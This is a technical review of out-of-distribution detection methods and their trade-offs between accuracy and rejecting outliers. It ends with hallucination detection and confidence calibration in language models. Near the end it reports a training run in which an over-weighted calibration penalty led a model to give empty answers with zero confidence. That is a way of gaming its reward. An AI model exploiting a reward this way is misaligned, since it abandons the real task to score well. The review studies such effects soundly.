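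The table is unfair to Outlier Exposure, which is designed for a clean collection of outliers. Here, nine tenths of its supposed outliers are ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures, so it trains the classifier to make uncertain predictions on known data. The formula for its ideal prediction shows the effect on two pictures with a class probability of 0.95, one with a density ratio of 0.1 and the other with a ratio of 2, given a weight of 0.5 and 100 classes. With clean outliers, their confidences would be 0.91 and 0.48, which are easy to tell apart. With this wild sample, they would be 0.66 and 0.62. When the researchers raised the outlier share in the wild data from 10% to 90%, the method's false acceptance rate on scenes fell from 60% to 20%.

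### What the accuracy column can show

SAL's accuracy is 2.25 points below the ordinary classifier's. Du and colleagues attribute this gap to SAL having only 25,000 labelled images, while the methods without wild data had all 50,000. But SAL's training also included the second term. Separating the two effects would require a network trained on the same 25,000 images with α = 0, which the table doesn't include.

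In the paper's main table, which uses a 10% outlier share, SAL is 1.5 points less accurate than WOODS. Missing labels cannot explain this gap, because both methods had the same training data. But the gap may not mean much. At outlier shares of 5%, 20%, 50% and 90%, the two methods are within 0.4 points of each other, and each is ahead twice.

The paper's explanation also has a problem. SAL begins by training a classifier on the labelled sample alone, and an appendix lists that network's accuracy as 75.96%, the same as the ordinary classifier's. If this network learned from 25,000 labels, halving the labels didn't reduce accuracy, and the later training with the second term caused the whole drop. If it learned from all 50,000, the figure isn't SAL's real starting point.

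In one variant of SAL, the researchers gave the wild inputs random labels instead of predicted ones. The filter then picked out the wrong inputs, and the average false acceptance rate rose to 57%. Accuracy was 73.68%, almost exactly the same as for the version that worked. Since the network loses just as much accuracy when detection is bad, good detection does not cause the loss.

The missing labels presumably did not raise accuracy, so the gap to the ordinary classifier is a rough upper limit on how much the second term reduces accuracy. For SAL and WOODS, the gap is at most about 2.5 points on this network. SAL loses about one point on each of two other architectures, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, while WOODS loses about one point on ResNet-18 and almost nothing on ResNet-34. Outlier Exposure loses between 3.3 and 4.3 points on all three networks.

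SAL's 2.25-point loss of accuracy is easier to justify when outliers are common. Compared with softmax confidence, SAL accepts 78 percentage points fewer outliers. If 10% of inputs are outliers, this is worth the lost accuracy as long as accepting an outlier is at least 0.26 times as bad as a misclassification. If 1% are outliers, accepting one has to be at least 2.9 times as bad, and if 0.1% are, at least 29 times. These thresholds nearly double if SAL is compared with ASH, which also needs no retraining. They also assume that SAL's 1.88% acceptance rate holds for the outliers that occur in use.

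### How shared features create conflict

The ideal classifier does not depend on α, so any real loss of accuracy most likely comes from the classifier and the selector sharing features. Narasimhan and colleagues write their decoupled loss with separate outputs for the classifier and the selector, but note that computing both outputs from the same features couples them again.

Let g_A be the gradient of the accuracy loss with respect to the shared weights, and g_R the gradient of the reliability loss. A small training step of size s moves the weights by −s·(g_A + α·g_R), which changes the accuracy loss by approximately

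−s · ( |g_A|² + α · g_A·g_R )

If the two gradients point in similar directions, g_A·g_R is positive and the second term speeds up learning to classify. If they point in opposing directions, the second term slows that learning and, beyond a certain α, makes the classifier worse. Suppose the gradients have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.2. At α = 1 the bracket is 0.8 |g_A|², so the classifier still improves. At α = 10, the weight SAL uses, it is −|g_A|², and the classifier gets worse. SAL also starts from a fully trained classifier, whose own gradient is small, so even a mild conflict could matter. This would explain why accuracy fell equally with good and bad outliers, but it is a conjecture.

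The two terms can also help each other. If a network that classifies cats and trucks also learned to reject dogs, it would have to represent cats in more detail, and some of that detail might help it classify unusual cats.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found that more accurate classifiers tended to detect outliers better only up to a point, although researchers used to think that good classifiers are also good detectors. The study applied 21 detection scores to eight collections of outliers, using 56 networks with the same architecture and ImageNet training data but different training methods. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection performance was 0.38 for networks up to the accuracy of the standard network, 76.19%, and −0.08 for those above it.

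Because −0.08 is close to zero, it is safer to say that accuracy stops predicting detection than to describe a rise followed by a fall, as Krumpl and colleagues do. The decline was pronounced for the ReAct score but absent for one of the others. None of the 56 networks was trained with outliers, so the study can't show how a second term affects accuracy. It does show that lowering the accuracy risk further will not by itself reduce the reliability risk.

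Li and colleagues (2026) improved both without training on outliers. Their training recipe, SURE+, blends and distorts training images, averages the network's weights over time, and favours solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. They measure reliability with an F1 score, which is high when the system accepts most known inputs, labels them correctly and accepts little else. With softmax confidence as the only score, F1 rose from 67.4 to 70.7 for outliers similar to the known data and from 57.0 to 61.4 for very different ones.

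Some training recipes improve accuracy but not performance on outliers. SURE, the predecessor of SURE+, had an accuracy of 80.6% but scored only 53.1 on the very different outliers, worse than ordinary training. Nearly all of SURE+'s gain over ordinary training on those outliers came from its last ingredient, a strong pixel-level distortion of the training images.

This gives Du's objective a stronger baseline to beat. Most comparisons so far are between a network trained with a second term and a plainly trained one, and better regularisation might achieve some of what the term does without reducing accuracy. The right test would add the term to a recipe like SURE+. Li and colleagues (2026) leave training with outliers to future work.

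### A cost that ordinary accuracy does not show

A designer who measures accuracy only on pictures like the training data can miss a larger loss on pictures of the same classes whose appearance has changed. Li and colleagues (2025) trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one by ordinary empirical risk minimisation and one with Outlier Exposure, using the TIN-597 dataset as the outliers. The second network was better at detecting most collections of unfamiliar objects, though not handwritten digits. It was less accurate on known data, and its accuracy was more than 10% lower on pictures of the known classes whose appearance had changed.

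The objective may explain this. If an input occurs only among the borrowed images, the ideal prediction gives every label the same probability, with no preference for the right one. A car in heavy snow may be close to this case, especially if the network generalises broadly from the borrowed images.

Neither term of the combined risk penalises this error. The accuracy risk covers only known data, and the reliability risk rewards the system for rejecting everything else. Li and colleagues (2025) conclude that designers have to choose between generalising to changed inputs and detecting them, and that many would prefer a system that handles a noisy picture to one that flags it. It is less clear that the damage extends to VOS or SAL, which train a selector on the outliers and don't train the classifier to make uniform predictions on them. The accuracies reported for SAL all come from ordinary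 CIFAR test images, so they don't show whether it generalises less well to changed ones.

### When the test outliers are different

Narasimhan and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as known data and tested selectors on outliers that matched the training outliers and on outliers that did not. One selector learned the density ratio from wild data through the decoupled loss. Two others used only known data and replaced the density ratio with an existing score.

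Their measure covers both kinds of mistake, and lower scores are better. At each rejection rate, they add the misclassified known inputs, weighted by 0.25, to the accepted outliers, weighted by 0.75, and divide the sum by the number of accepted inputs. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Half of the test inputs are outliers, so even a perfect selector has to accept some of them when it rejects few inputs. With a perfect classifier, a perfect selector would score about 0.115 and random rejection would score 0.375.

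The known-data rows below use the simpler of the two scores, the total size of the network's features. The averages can be calculated from the other columns.

| Outliers in the wild sample | Selector | House numbers | Places | LSUN | LSUN, resized | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300K Random Images | known data only | 0.223 | 0.286 | 0.226 | 0.294 | 0.241 | 0.254 |
| 300K Random Images | trained with outliers | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.243 | 0.187 | 0.249 | 0.255 |
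| OpenImages | known data only | 0.248 | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.202 | 0.232 | 0.223 |
| OpenImages | trained with outliers | 0.315 | 0.182 | 0.267 | 0.186 | 0.292 | 0.248 |
| Same as in the test | known data only | 0.196 | 0.210 | 0.226 | 0.223 | 0.318 | 0.235 |
| Same as in the test | trained with outliers | 0.221 | 0.199 | 0.209 | 0.215 | 0.218 | 0.212 |

One or the other of the two known-data selectors is the best method in seven of the ten mismatched comparisons. When the outliers match, the selector trained with outliers is best in five of seven (the paper has two more collections for this case). The wild samples were also 90% outliers in the mismatched case and only 10% in the matched case, so the trained selector did worse under mismatch despite having a much purer sample of outliers.

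The scores are noisy, however. A selector that uses only known data can't be affected by the choice of training outliers, yet its score on the resized LSUN pictures is 0.294 in one mismatched experiment and 0.202 in the other. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between methods. The averages support the modest conclusion that training with the wrong outliers gave no advantage over using none.

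Du and colleagues found better transfer. In an appendix, they used CIFAR-10 as the known data and 300K Random Images, a general image collection, as the wild outliers, then tested on the five usual collections. The table compares average false acceptance rates with those from the matched CIFAR-10 experiment.

| Method | FPR95, matched outliers (%) | FPR95, unseen outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 7.4 | 17.9 |
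| WOODS | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| SAL | 0.7 | 7.5 |

SAL's rate is ten times as high on unseen outliers, but still lower than that of any method in the paper that used only known data. The best of those, KNN+, accepted 10.3% of outliers, so SAL's lead shrinks from 9.6 points to 2.8. Outlier Exposure loses its lead altogether, since ASH accepted 17.0% without retraining. The general collection probably helps because it is so varied. But such results depend heavily on the set-up. WOODS accepted 5.7% of house numbers here, but 72% in one experiment in its original paper, after training with a general collection of photographs.

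A smaller change in the outliers did more damage. The known data was CIFAR-100, and the outliers came from two versions of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. One version was cropped to size and the other was resized. SAL accepted 43% of the resized pictures after training with the cropped ones, and 19% of the cropped pictures after training with the resized ones. Both versions come from the same collection, so the selector had probably learned to recognise traces of how the pictures were prepared, as well as their content. A new lens or different compression on a road camera could cause a similar problem.

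Outliers that resemble known data are hard to detect even when the training and test outliers match. When CIFAR-10 was the known data and CIFAR-100 supplied the outliers for both training and testing, SAL accepted 24.5% of the outliers as known data and WOODS accepted 38.9%. With the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 as known data and the other 50 as outliers, the rates were 29.7% and 41.3%. The 1.88% in the main table is therefore low partly because the outliers were easy to detect, and partly because the training and test outliers matched.

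### Why the learned distinction does not carry over

Li and colleagues (2025) tried the most direct version of the added term, an extra class for outliers. They trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as known data and cups and skyscrapers as outliers, then tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

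A second experiment used features from networks trained on ImageNet to measure how far each picture was from the known data, first in all directions of the feature space and then only in the few that were most useful for detecting a given collection of outliers. Restricting the directions this way improved detection by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection, ImageNet-OOD, made detection worse on textures and on plants and animals. This suggests that the difficulty lies in knowing which directions to use. Known data alone doesn't reveal them, and a sample of outliers reveals them only for outliers of that kind.

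Larger networks reduce the problem slowly. Even the largest network in the study, trained on internet-scale data, had what the researchers call an irreducible error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

The critique by Li and colleagues (2025) is usually directed at detectors that never see an outlier, and on that point it supports Du. They object that such detectors check for unusual features or an uncertain label instead of estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. A well-chosen second term does estimate this probability, but they object that it does so for only one particular different distribution. They accept an "anything else" class if its examples represent the outliers the system will meet, but consider this unrealistic in many cases, including autonomous driving.

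Later work qualifies the critique. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, checked whether each failure came from the detector or from the features. In two of five tasks, a classifier trained on labelled outliers ranked known data above outliers about 60% of the time, about eight points better than the average detector. In the other three, it did no better than chance. A better score could therefore recover some of the loss in the first two tasks, while retraining might help in the other three by creating new features. Results varied a lot around these averages, and in some individual settings the features contained a strong signal that the detectors missed.

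*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a simpler cause for some bad results. A widely used benchmark for outliers that resemble the training data had included one of the training classes among the outliers, so it penalised detectors for recognising that class. After this was corrected, the chance of ranking a known input above an outlier rose from 33% to 91%. The paper presents its finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' critique, because this error can be removed, unlike the one they describe.

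### What the independent benchmarks add

OpenOOD is a benchmark that fixes the data and the test procedure so that results from different methods are comparable. For CIFAR-100, it classes house numbers, textures and scenes as far outliers, and CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet as near ones. SAL's main table includes neither of the near datasets. OpenOOD also leaves out 2,502 Tiny ImageNet pictures and 1,305 scenes that overlap with the known data.

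Li and colleagues (2026) used this benchmark to compare one score with two. Adding a second score to softmax confidence lowered their overall measure of risk on CIFAR-100 by at most 3% for near outliers and 15% for far ones, and on ImageNet by at most 6% and 21%.

The same tests weaken one of the earlier results. In Narasimhan and colleagues' experiments, the selector that used known data and feature size scored 0.223 on house numbers, far better than confidence at 0.318. On OpenOOD with CIFAR-100, the two were practically identical, at 0.203 for near outliers and 0.368 for far ones. The measures and networks differ, so this isn't a failed replication, but it suggests that the strong results of known-data selectors under mismatch may depend as much on the particular experiment as SAL's do.

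Thresholds can also fail to transfer, even if the network stays the same. Li and colleagues (2026) chose a pair of thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier using CIFAR-10 pictures as the outliers, then tested the system with handwritten digits as the outliers. Its F1 score was 26.0, compared with 31.9 for thresholds chosen using the digits. The first pair required a confidence of at least 0.93, while the best pair for digits required only 0.37 and relied more on the other score. Thresholds chosen for photographs would therefore have rejected many good predictions unnecessarily when the outliers were digits.

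## The human judgement that remains

Li and colleagues could use CIFAR-10 pictures to choose thresholds only because someone had already decided that those pictures are outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Methods such as VOS and SAL need no labelled outliers for training, but people still supply information at several other points, some of it about outliers.

### What each method takes from people

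The table lists the main inputs to VOS, WOODS, SAL and the decoupled loss of Narasimhan and colleagues. The image counts are from the CIFAR experiments.

| Human input | VOS | WOODS | SAL | Decoupled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for known data | class and box of every object | class of 25,000 images | class of 25,000 images | class of 25,000 images |
| Source of training outliers | a rule for placing artificial ones | a wild sample | a wild sample | a wild sample |
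| Balance between the risks | weight β | limits on both errors on known data | weight of 10 | cost of an accepted outlier, cap on rejections |
| Threshold | accept 95% of known data | accept 95% of known data | accept 95% of known data | meet the cap |

A designer who runs VOS still has to choose the value of β, how many objects to store per class, and how unlikely a virtual outlier must be. Du and colleagues call the uncertainty loss in VOS "completely hyperparameter-free", but this is true only of the loss formula.

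The class labels also define what counts as new. CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks and CIFAR-100 has one for pickup trucks, so when CIFAR-100 supplies the outliers for CIFAR-10, a selector that accepts a pickup makes an error. Someone could reasonably have treated pickups as trucks instead. For the VOS tests, the researchers checked by hand that no outlier image contained a known class. Mistakes at this step can be serious, as with the benchmark that counted one of the training classes as an outlier.

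The weight is a judgement too, and it can change which method looks best. On LSUN scenes, Narasimhan and colleagues compared Outlier Exposure with the energy score of an ordinary network, which needs no outliers. The energy score was slightly better at α = 1 (0.262 against 0.270, where lower is better), but Outlier Exposure was clearly better at α = 9 (0.252 against 0.317).

### Samples certified as known

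The decoupled loss also needs a set of "strictly inlier" inputs, meaning inputs that no outlier could look like. Narasimhan and colleagues use this set to estimate the outlier share π. At such an input, the density ratio of outliers to known data is zero, so the input is 1 − π times as common in wild data as in known data. Averaging the estimated ratio of wild to known data over the set gives an estimate of 1 − π.

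In the experiments, the researchers held out 5% of the CIFAR-100 test set (500 images) and treated all of them as strictly inlier, though nobody had certified them. This works if outliers never overlap with known data. If a share q of the outliers falls where known data also occurs, the average over random known inputs is 1 − π(1 − q), so the estimate of the outlier share is π(1 − q).

If π is 0.1 and half of the outliers overlap with known data, the estimate is 0.05. In the earlier road example, the helicopter was 1.10 times as common in wild data as in known data, and the clear car 0.91 times. With the wrong π, the helicopter's density ratio is 3 instead of 2, and the car's is −0.8, which is impossible. A person could avoid the error by picking out unmistakable cars, but would then be judging what outliers can look like. The shortcut probably did little harm with CIFAR-100 and house numbers,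 which hardly overlap.

### Outliers used for tuning

WOODS stands for "Wild OOD detection sans-Supervision", but its experiments used labelled outliers to choose settings. Katz-Samuels and colleagues put 70% of each outlier collection into training and validation, and used 30% of that portion, about a fifth of the collection, as labelled outliers for validation. In the experiments with a general image collection, the same split gives about 89,000 labelled outliers. They used the validation data to choose among two penalty multipliers and three step sizes.

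These choices can affect whether training is stable. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares detection methods on pictures of plant diseases, reports that WOODS trained stably only after careful tuning of three such settings.

A designer could instead rank the settings without labels, by how little wild data each selector accepts when all of them accept the same share of known data. This requires a large unlabelled sample, because at π = 0.1 a difference of 5 percentage points in the false acceptance rate changes the wild acceptance rate by only half a point. Estimating each wild acceptance rate to within a quarter of a point takes about 295,000 independent inputs by Hoeffding's inequality.

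Du and colleagues mention no validation outliers for SAL, and Narasimhan and colleagues include none in their list of training settings. Labelled outliers can still influence a method indirectly. The SAL paper reports that the false acceptance rate on Textures rises from 5.7% to 7.8% as the number of gradient directions used by the filter increases from one to six. Anyone who now uses a single direction because it did best is relying on labelled test outliers. The effect is small here, but the same reliance occurs whenever researchers keep design choices that score well on the usual benchmarks.

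### The price of checking

Setting the threshold requires no outliers, because the share of known data the selector accepts can be measured on a fresh sample of known inputs. A cap on all rejections is even easier to enforce, since it only requires counting rejections in an unlabelled stream.

The share of known data that a threshold accepts doesn't determine its false acceptance rate. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, SAL's threshold always accepted 95% of known data. It wrongly accepted only 0.02% of resized LSUN pictures in the main experiment, but 43% of resized Tiny ImageNet pictures in another experiment, where SAL had been trained on cropped ones.

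To measure the false acceptance rate, someone has to label outliers. For an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, n is 738. If the designer draws inputs at random from the wild stream, most of the labelling effort goes into known data:

| Outlier share | Random inputs to label | Working time at 5 seconds each |
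|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 7,400 | 10 hours |
| 1% | about 74,000 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | about 740,000 | 1,000 hours |

A car manufacturer can easily afford ten hours of labelling, but a thousand hours is a significant expense, and real streams are probably closer to the bottom of the table.

Answering a yes-or-no question about the selector can require fewer labels. If the selector rejects all of 29 randomly drawn outliers, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than 10% of outliers. At π = 0.1, finding 29 outliers takes about 290 labels. But a good selector often fails such a short test. One that accepts 5% of outliers has only a 23% chance of rejecting all 29.

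The designer should use the labels to count accepted outliers directly, not to estimate π. Suppose π is 0.1 and the selector accepts 95% of known data and 5% of outliers. A thousand random labels then include about 100 outliers, and the fraction of these accepted is usually within about 4 percentage points of the true 5%. The same labels give π to within about 2 points, but with that error in π, the formula that derives false acceptance from wild acceptance can give anything from 0% to 19%.

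### Choosing which inputs to label

When inputs are chosen for labelling at random, most of them are ordinary traffic. An alternative is to label only the inputs that look suspicious. Bai, Du and colleagues (2024) used this approach for training in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*. The known data was CIFAR-10, and the wild stream was 40% ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, 50% CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, and 10% outliers. They ranked the stream by SAL's gradient score and selected a limited number of pictures for labelling. An annotator gave each selected picture one of the ten known labels or marked it as new. The noisy pictures then helped to train the classifier, and the new ones helped to train the selector, under Du's combined objective with α = 10.

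These labels determine whether an unusual input belongs to a new class or is a known object in bad weather, which unlabelled data cannot do. WOODS accepted 6% of Textures pictures in its original CIFAR-10 experiment, where the rest of the stream was ordinary known data. In this stream it accepted 39%, probably because it used its few permitted rejections on noisy pictures, which were five times as common as outliers.

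The next table shows how much the labels helped when the outliers came from Textures. The first row is SCONE, an earlier method for such mixed streams by some of the same researchers. It uses no labels from the stream.

| Labels from the stream | FPR95 (%) | Accuracy on noisy pictures (%) | Accuracy on ordinary pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SCONE) | 37.2 | 85.6 | 94.0 |
| 100 | 22.2 | 86.6 | 95.0 |
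| 500 | 7.5 | 90.0 | 94.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 90.3 | 94.3 |
| 2,000 | 3.6 | 91.1 | 94.4 |

Five hundred labels remove most of the error, and unlike several methods in earlier experiments, this one does not reduce accuracy in exchange. WOODS already accepted only about 2% of outliers on house numbers and LSUN scenes, so there was less room for improvement. A thousand labels lowered the share to about 0.1%. In each case the test outliers came from the same collection as the labelled ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain transfers to other outliers.

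With only 100 labels, the way of choosing them mattered a great deal:

| Pictures selected | Ordinary | Noisy | New | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0 | 57 | 43 | 22.2 |
| Scores nearest the filter's threshold | 44 | 50 | 6 | 41.7 |
| A mixture of both | 25 | 51 | 24 | 36.2 |

Labelling the borderline cases is a common strategy for improving a classifier. Here it found only six outliers, and the resulting selector was worse than SCONE, which had no labels.

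With 1,000 labels, the method of choosing which examples to label mattered less. Random selection gave an FPR95 of 9.5%, compared with 4.9% for the gradient score. Selection by energy did worse than random, at 10.9%. Random selection achieved 86% of the gradient score's improvement over SCONE. A random thousand contains about 100 outliers, which seems to be enough for the selector to learn most of what is useful about textures.

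### Why a targeted sample misleads an audit

The 100 highest-scoring pictures included 43 outliers, although outliers made up only 10% of the stream. An auditor who treated those pictures as typical would overestimate π by a factor of more than four. They would probably also underestimate the false acceptance rate, because the gradient score misses outliers that the network classifies with near certainty, such as the helicopter.

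Survey statisticians correct for this by sampling at random within groups and weighting each group's answers by the group's size. Suppose a designer has recorded 100,000 inputs, again with π = 0.1 and a selector that accepts 95% of known data and 5% of outliers. A second score flags 10% of the accepted inputs as odd.

| Group | Inputs | Outliers | Labels | Outliers found, on average | Inputs per label |
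|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 14,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 339 | 28 |
| Accepted, flagged | 8,600 | 400 | 1,000 | 47 | 8.6 |
| Accepted, not flagged | 77,400 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 77.4 |

The naive estimate divides the accepted outliers found by all the outliers found, which gives about 12%. Multiplying each count by the number of inputs per label recovers 500 accepted outliers out of 10,000, which is the true rate of 5%.

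This estimate has a standard error of about 1.0 point. Random sampling would need about 4,700 labels to match it, so targeting saves nearly half the labelling. It can't save much more, because most of the remaining error comes from the accepted inputs that the second score did not flag. A single outlier found there counts as 77 and moves the estimate by about 0.8 points, and there is a 27% chance that the thousand labels include none. The designer cannot skip this group, because it contains the outliers that neither score detects.

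### Where a few labels help most

Training on the labels gives the largest measured improvement. But a large network can fit a few hundred labelled outliers perfectly, so its false acceptance rate on those same outliers is very little evidence of how good the selector has become.

Using labels for tuning makes them much less unreliable for auditing than using them for training does. If the designer uses 738 random outliers to choose among six finished selectors, the union bound from the start of this report still applies, and the winner's measured rate is within 6.1 points of its true rate, compared with 5 points for a single selector. With a thousand candidates, the margin is 8.5 points. A small labelled sample can therefore serve for both tuning and auditing, as long as it was not used in training.

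Auditing strengthens the justification most. The added term is hard to defend mainly because nobody can measure the false acceptance rate from known data, and an audit measures it. The audit requires only random draws from the stream and a person who can tell a new object from a known one. Its result does not depend on where the outliers lie, on a certified sample or on how the designer trained the selector. The audit is also a reason to draw training labels at random when the budget allows, since the designer can set some of them aside for it.

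At π = 0.1, however, the audit takes more labels than the training. Bai and colleagues' selector needed 1,000 labels from the stream for training, while measuring its false acceptance rate to within 5 points would take about 7,400 more, on randomly chosen inputs. The result would also be an average over whatever outliers the stream contained. If 700 of the 738 outliers were plastic bags and two were moose, the designer would learn almost nothing about how often the selector accepts moose.

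## The same objective in language models

All the failures so far began with an unfamiliar input, such as a helicopter or a moose, but a language model can also fail on an ordinary question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations. People often ask about birthdays, so a selector that looks for unusual inputs is unlikely to reject this question.

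Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes. A language model first learns to imitate a large body of text by minimising cross-entropy. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can only memorise them. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how often a fact missing from the sample will come up. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong, unless later training teaches it to say that it doesn't know. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), contrasts such one-off details with regularities like grammar, where errors are not inevitable.

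We therefore redefine the reliability risk, for now, as the expected loss from failing to tell the model's true answers from its false ones. This risk is much easier to measure than the old one because a sample of questions with known answers includes the model's own mistakes, whereas a sample of known data contains no outliers. If the model gets 4,000 of 10,000 questions wrong, we can use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate, to within about two percentage points, the share of false answers that a selector accepts. The estimate holds only for questions from the same distribution, and someone has to know the right answers.

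### HaloScope: sorting answers without labels

Chapter 10 of Du's thesis tries to do without the right answers. The method, which Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, published first as a paper, treats a language model's recorded answers as wild data, in which a fraction π are false. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model a collection of questions and record one answer to each. Nobody checks the answers.
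2. Run each question and answer through the model and record its internal activations at the last token (a word or word fragment) in one chosen layer. Subtract the average over all the answers, which leaves a list of numbers f for each answer.
3. Find the k directions v₁, …, v_k along which these lists vary most. They span a subspace of the activations. The singular value σ_j measures how much the lists vary along v_j.
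4. Give each answer a membership score, (1/k) · Σ σ_j · (f·v_j)², which is high if the answer lies far from the average within the subspace.
5. Mark answers above a threshold T as false and the rest as true.
6. Train a small two-layer network, the truthfulness classifier, to predict these marks from the activations.

HaloScope's thresholding step resembles SAL's gradient filter, but SAL had a clean sample of known data for one side of its selector, whereas HaloScope gets both sides from the same uncertain threshold. HaloScope also leaves the language model unchanged and minimises only an estimate of the reliability risk. It therefore provides evidence about replacing labels, but not about training for both risks together.

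The method assumes that false answers are a minority and lie farther from the average than true ones. Confirming this requires labelled answers. If half the questions were about sport and half about history, the activations might vary most by topic. And if most of the answers were false, the true ones might lie farther from the average.

Du and colleagues set aside 100 question-answer pairs to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. They write that the method needs no manual annotation, but choosing these settings by how well they detect false answers requires knowing which of the 100 answers are false. Adding up the scores from all layers, instead of choosing the best layer, lowered performance on one dataset from 78.6% to 65.8%.

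The next table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-2-7b, a small open model. The AUROC here is the chance, in percent, that a true answer scores higher than a false one. An answer counts as true if its automatically measured similarity to a reference answer is high enough.

| Method | Answers sampled per question | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer's words are) | one | 56.8 | 72.1 | 69.5 | 78.5 |
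| Semantic entropy (how much answers differ in meaning) | several | 62.2 | 73.2 | 63.2 | 73.9 |
| Lexical similarity (how much answers overlap in wording) | several | 55.7 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 44.4 |
| CCS, trained on the model's own answers | one | 68.0 | 63.6 | 51.3 | 80.4 |
| HaloScope | one | 78.6 | 77.4 | 76.4 | 94.0 |

CCS trains a classifier to give a statement and its negation opposite truth values. HaloScope beats the best alternative by 10.7 points on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and by 13.7 on TyDiQA-GP, a reading test. Its lead on TriviaQA and CoQA is less than two points, though the runner-up there must sample ten answers to each question.

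Some of HaloScope's lead on a second model, OPT-6.7b, may come from tuning on test results. Du and colleagues compared activations from three places inside a layer and used the best place for each model in their main table. If they had used LLaMA's best place for OPT too, HaloScope's lead on TyDiQA-GP with OPT would have been 0.4 points instead of 5.7.

A classifier trained on true labels for the same TruthfulQA answers reached 81.0%, only 2.4 points above HaloScope. That is encouraging, but the comparison uses little data. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, with about 200 for testing and 500 for training, and the sampling error in each figure is around three points. HaloScope removed the need for about 500 labels but still used 100 others.

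The transfer result is also narrower than it sounds, because only the directions were transferred between datasets. Du and colleagues took directions from TriviaQA, scored unlabelled TruthfulQA answers along them, and trained a new classifier on those answers. HaloScope still reached 76.3% on TruthfulQA, but this is a much easier test than SAL's, which applied a finished selector to unfamiliar outliers. Du and colleagues leave that harder case to future work.

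### Reliability as calibration

A model can also state how confident it is, and the designer can decide what to do with the answer. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning it is right about 70% of the time when it states a confidence of 70%. The reliability risk in this case is the expected penalty for misstating confidence.

Reinforcement learning usually makes calibration worse. The model writes several answers to each question, a checker gives 1 point to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer, and subtract a penalty:

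reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The squared gap is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts. One minus this reward is a loss equal to the squared gap, plus 1 if the answer is wrong. Maximising the reward is therefore the same as minimising Du's combined risk with α = 1.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct, and let λ be the weight on the penalty. The expected reward is

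p − λ · [ p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² ]

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to q is 2λ(p − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model reports its true chance of success, q = p, and the bracketed term then simplifies to p(1 − p).

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answers. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. "Other datasets" refers to six datasets that the model did not train on.

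| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward, then the penalty on the confidence part only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.25 |
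| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness reward, then the penalty alone on the whole output | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

Accuracy was 0.9 points lower with the combined reward, which is within sampling error for 1,000 test questions. In the last row, α was so large that accuracy no longer counted, and the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated.

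The separate classifier in the third row is the strongest alternative to joint training, because it leaves the answering model unchanged. On HotpotQA, joint training did slightly better than the classifier. After training on mathematics problems, both had a calibration error of 0.10, but the classifier was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). The case for joint training is therefore modest here, though it avoids running a second model of the same size.

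A model can also have a low calibration error even if its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to trust. For example, one that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.62 · 0.38, or about 0.24. Training with the combined reward gave a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the correctness reward, so lowering confidence overall could account for most of the improvement. The model did learn something about individual questions, since it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 69% of the time.

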